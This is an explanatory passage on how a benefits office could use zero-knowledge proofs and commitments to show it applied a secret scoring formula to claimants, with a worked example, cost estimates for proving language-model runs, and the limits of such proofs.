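A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. It relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. The benefits office could use one to prove that it applied the same secret formula to every claimant.

The office first has to commit to its five parameters, so that it cannot change them later. To avoid decimals, it multiplies them by ten, which gives −30, 8, 5, 6 and 12. For each number a, it picks a secret random number r and publishes

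C(a) = g^a × h^r

where g and h are public numbers, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a very large prime number. The random r hides a. The office also cannot later pretend that it chose a different a, provided it doesn't know how g and h are related.

These commitments have a useful property. Multiplying two of them adds the numbers inside, because g^a × g^b = g^(a+b). For the 26-year-old claimant with two missed appointments, a recent move and weak language skills, anyone can therefore calculate

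C(−30) × C(8)² × C(5) × C(6) × C(12)

from the published commitments. The number inside is −30 + 16 + 5 + 6 + 12 = 9, which is ten times the claimant's z of 0.9. The examiner now has a commitment to the claimant's total without knowing the total or any of the parameters.

The office investigates anyone whose total is zero or more, so it only has to prove that the hidden number is not negative. It writes the number, 9, in binary as 1001 (8 + 1) and commits to each digit. A short proof shows that each digit is a 0 or a 1, without revealing which. The examiner checks that the digits, each multiplied by its place value, add up to the hidden total. A negative number cannot be written this way with a limited number of digits, so the total must be zero or more, and the decision to investigate follows from the formula.

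A computer can produce such a proof for a model with five parameters in a fraction of a second. For a neural network, the proof must cover billions of calculations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the classification of 100,000 letters a year would keep one machine busy for almost three years. The examiner could instead pick 300 letters at random after the office has made its decisions. Proving those would take about three days. If the office can prove all 300, the examiner can be 95% confident that the office departed from the committed model in no more than about 1% of cases.

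This is close to what Kroll and colleagues wanted, a system that can prove it applied an announced rule to everyone, except that here the rule stays secret. Kim's objection still applies, because every proof would be valid even if the formula were unfair, for example if the office had committed to a parameter of 60 for weak language skills. An office could also prove the error rates of its secret model on a set of past cases, but the examiner would have to choose those cases, since the office might pick ones that make the model look fair.

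A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. If a clerk has miscounted a claimant's missed appointments, the office can still prove that it calculated the score correctly from the wrong number. The claimant needs to see her own file to find the mistake.
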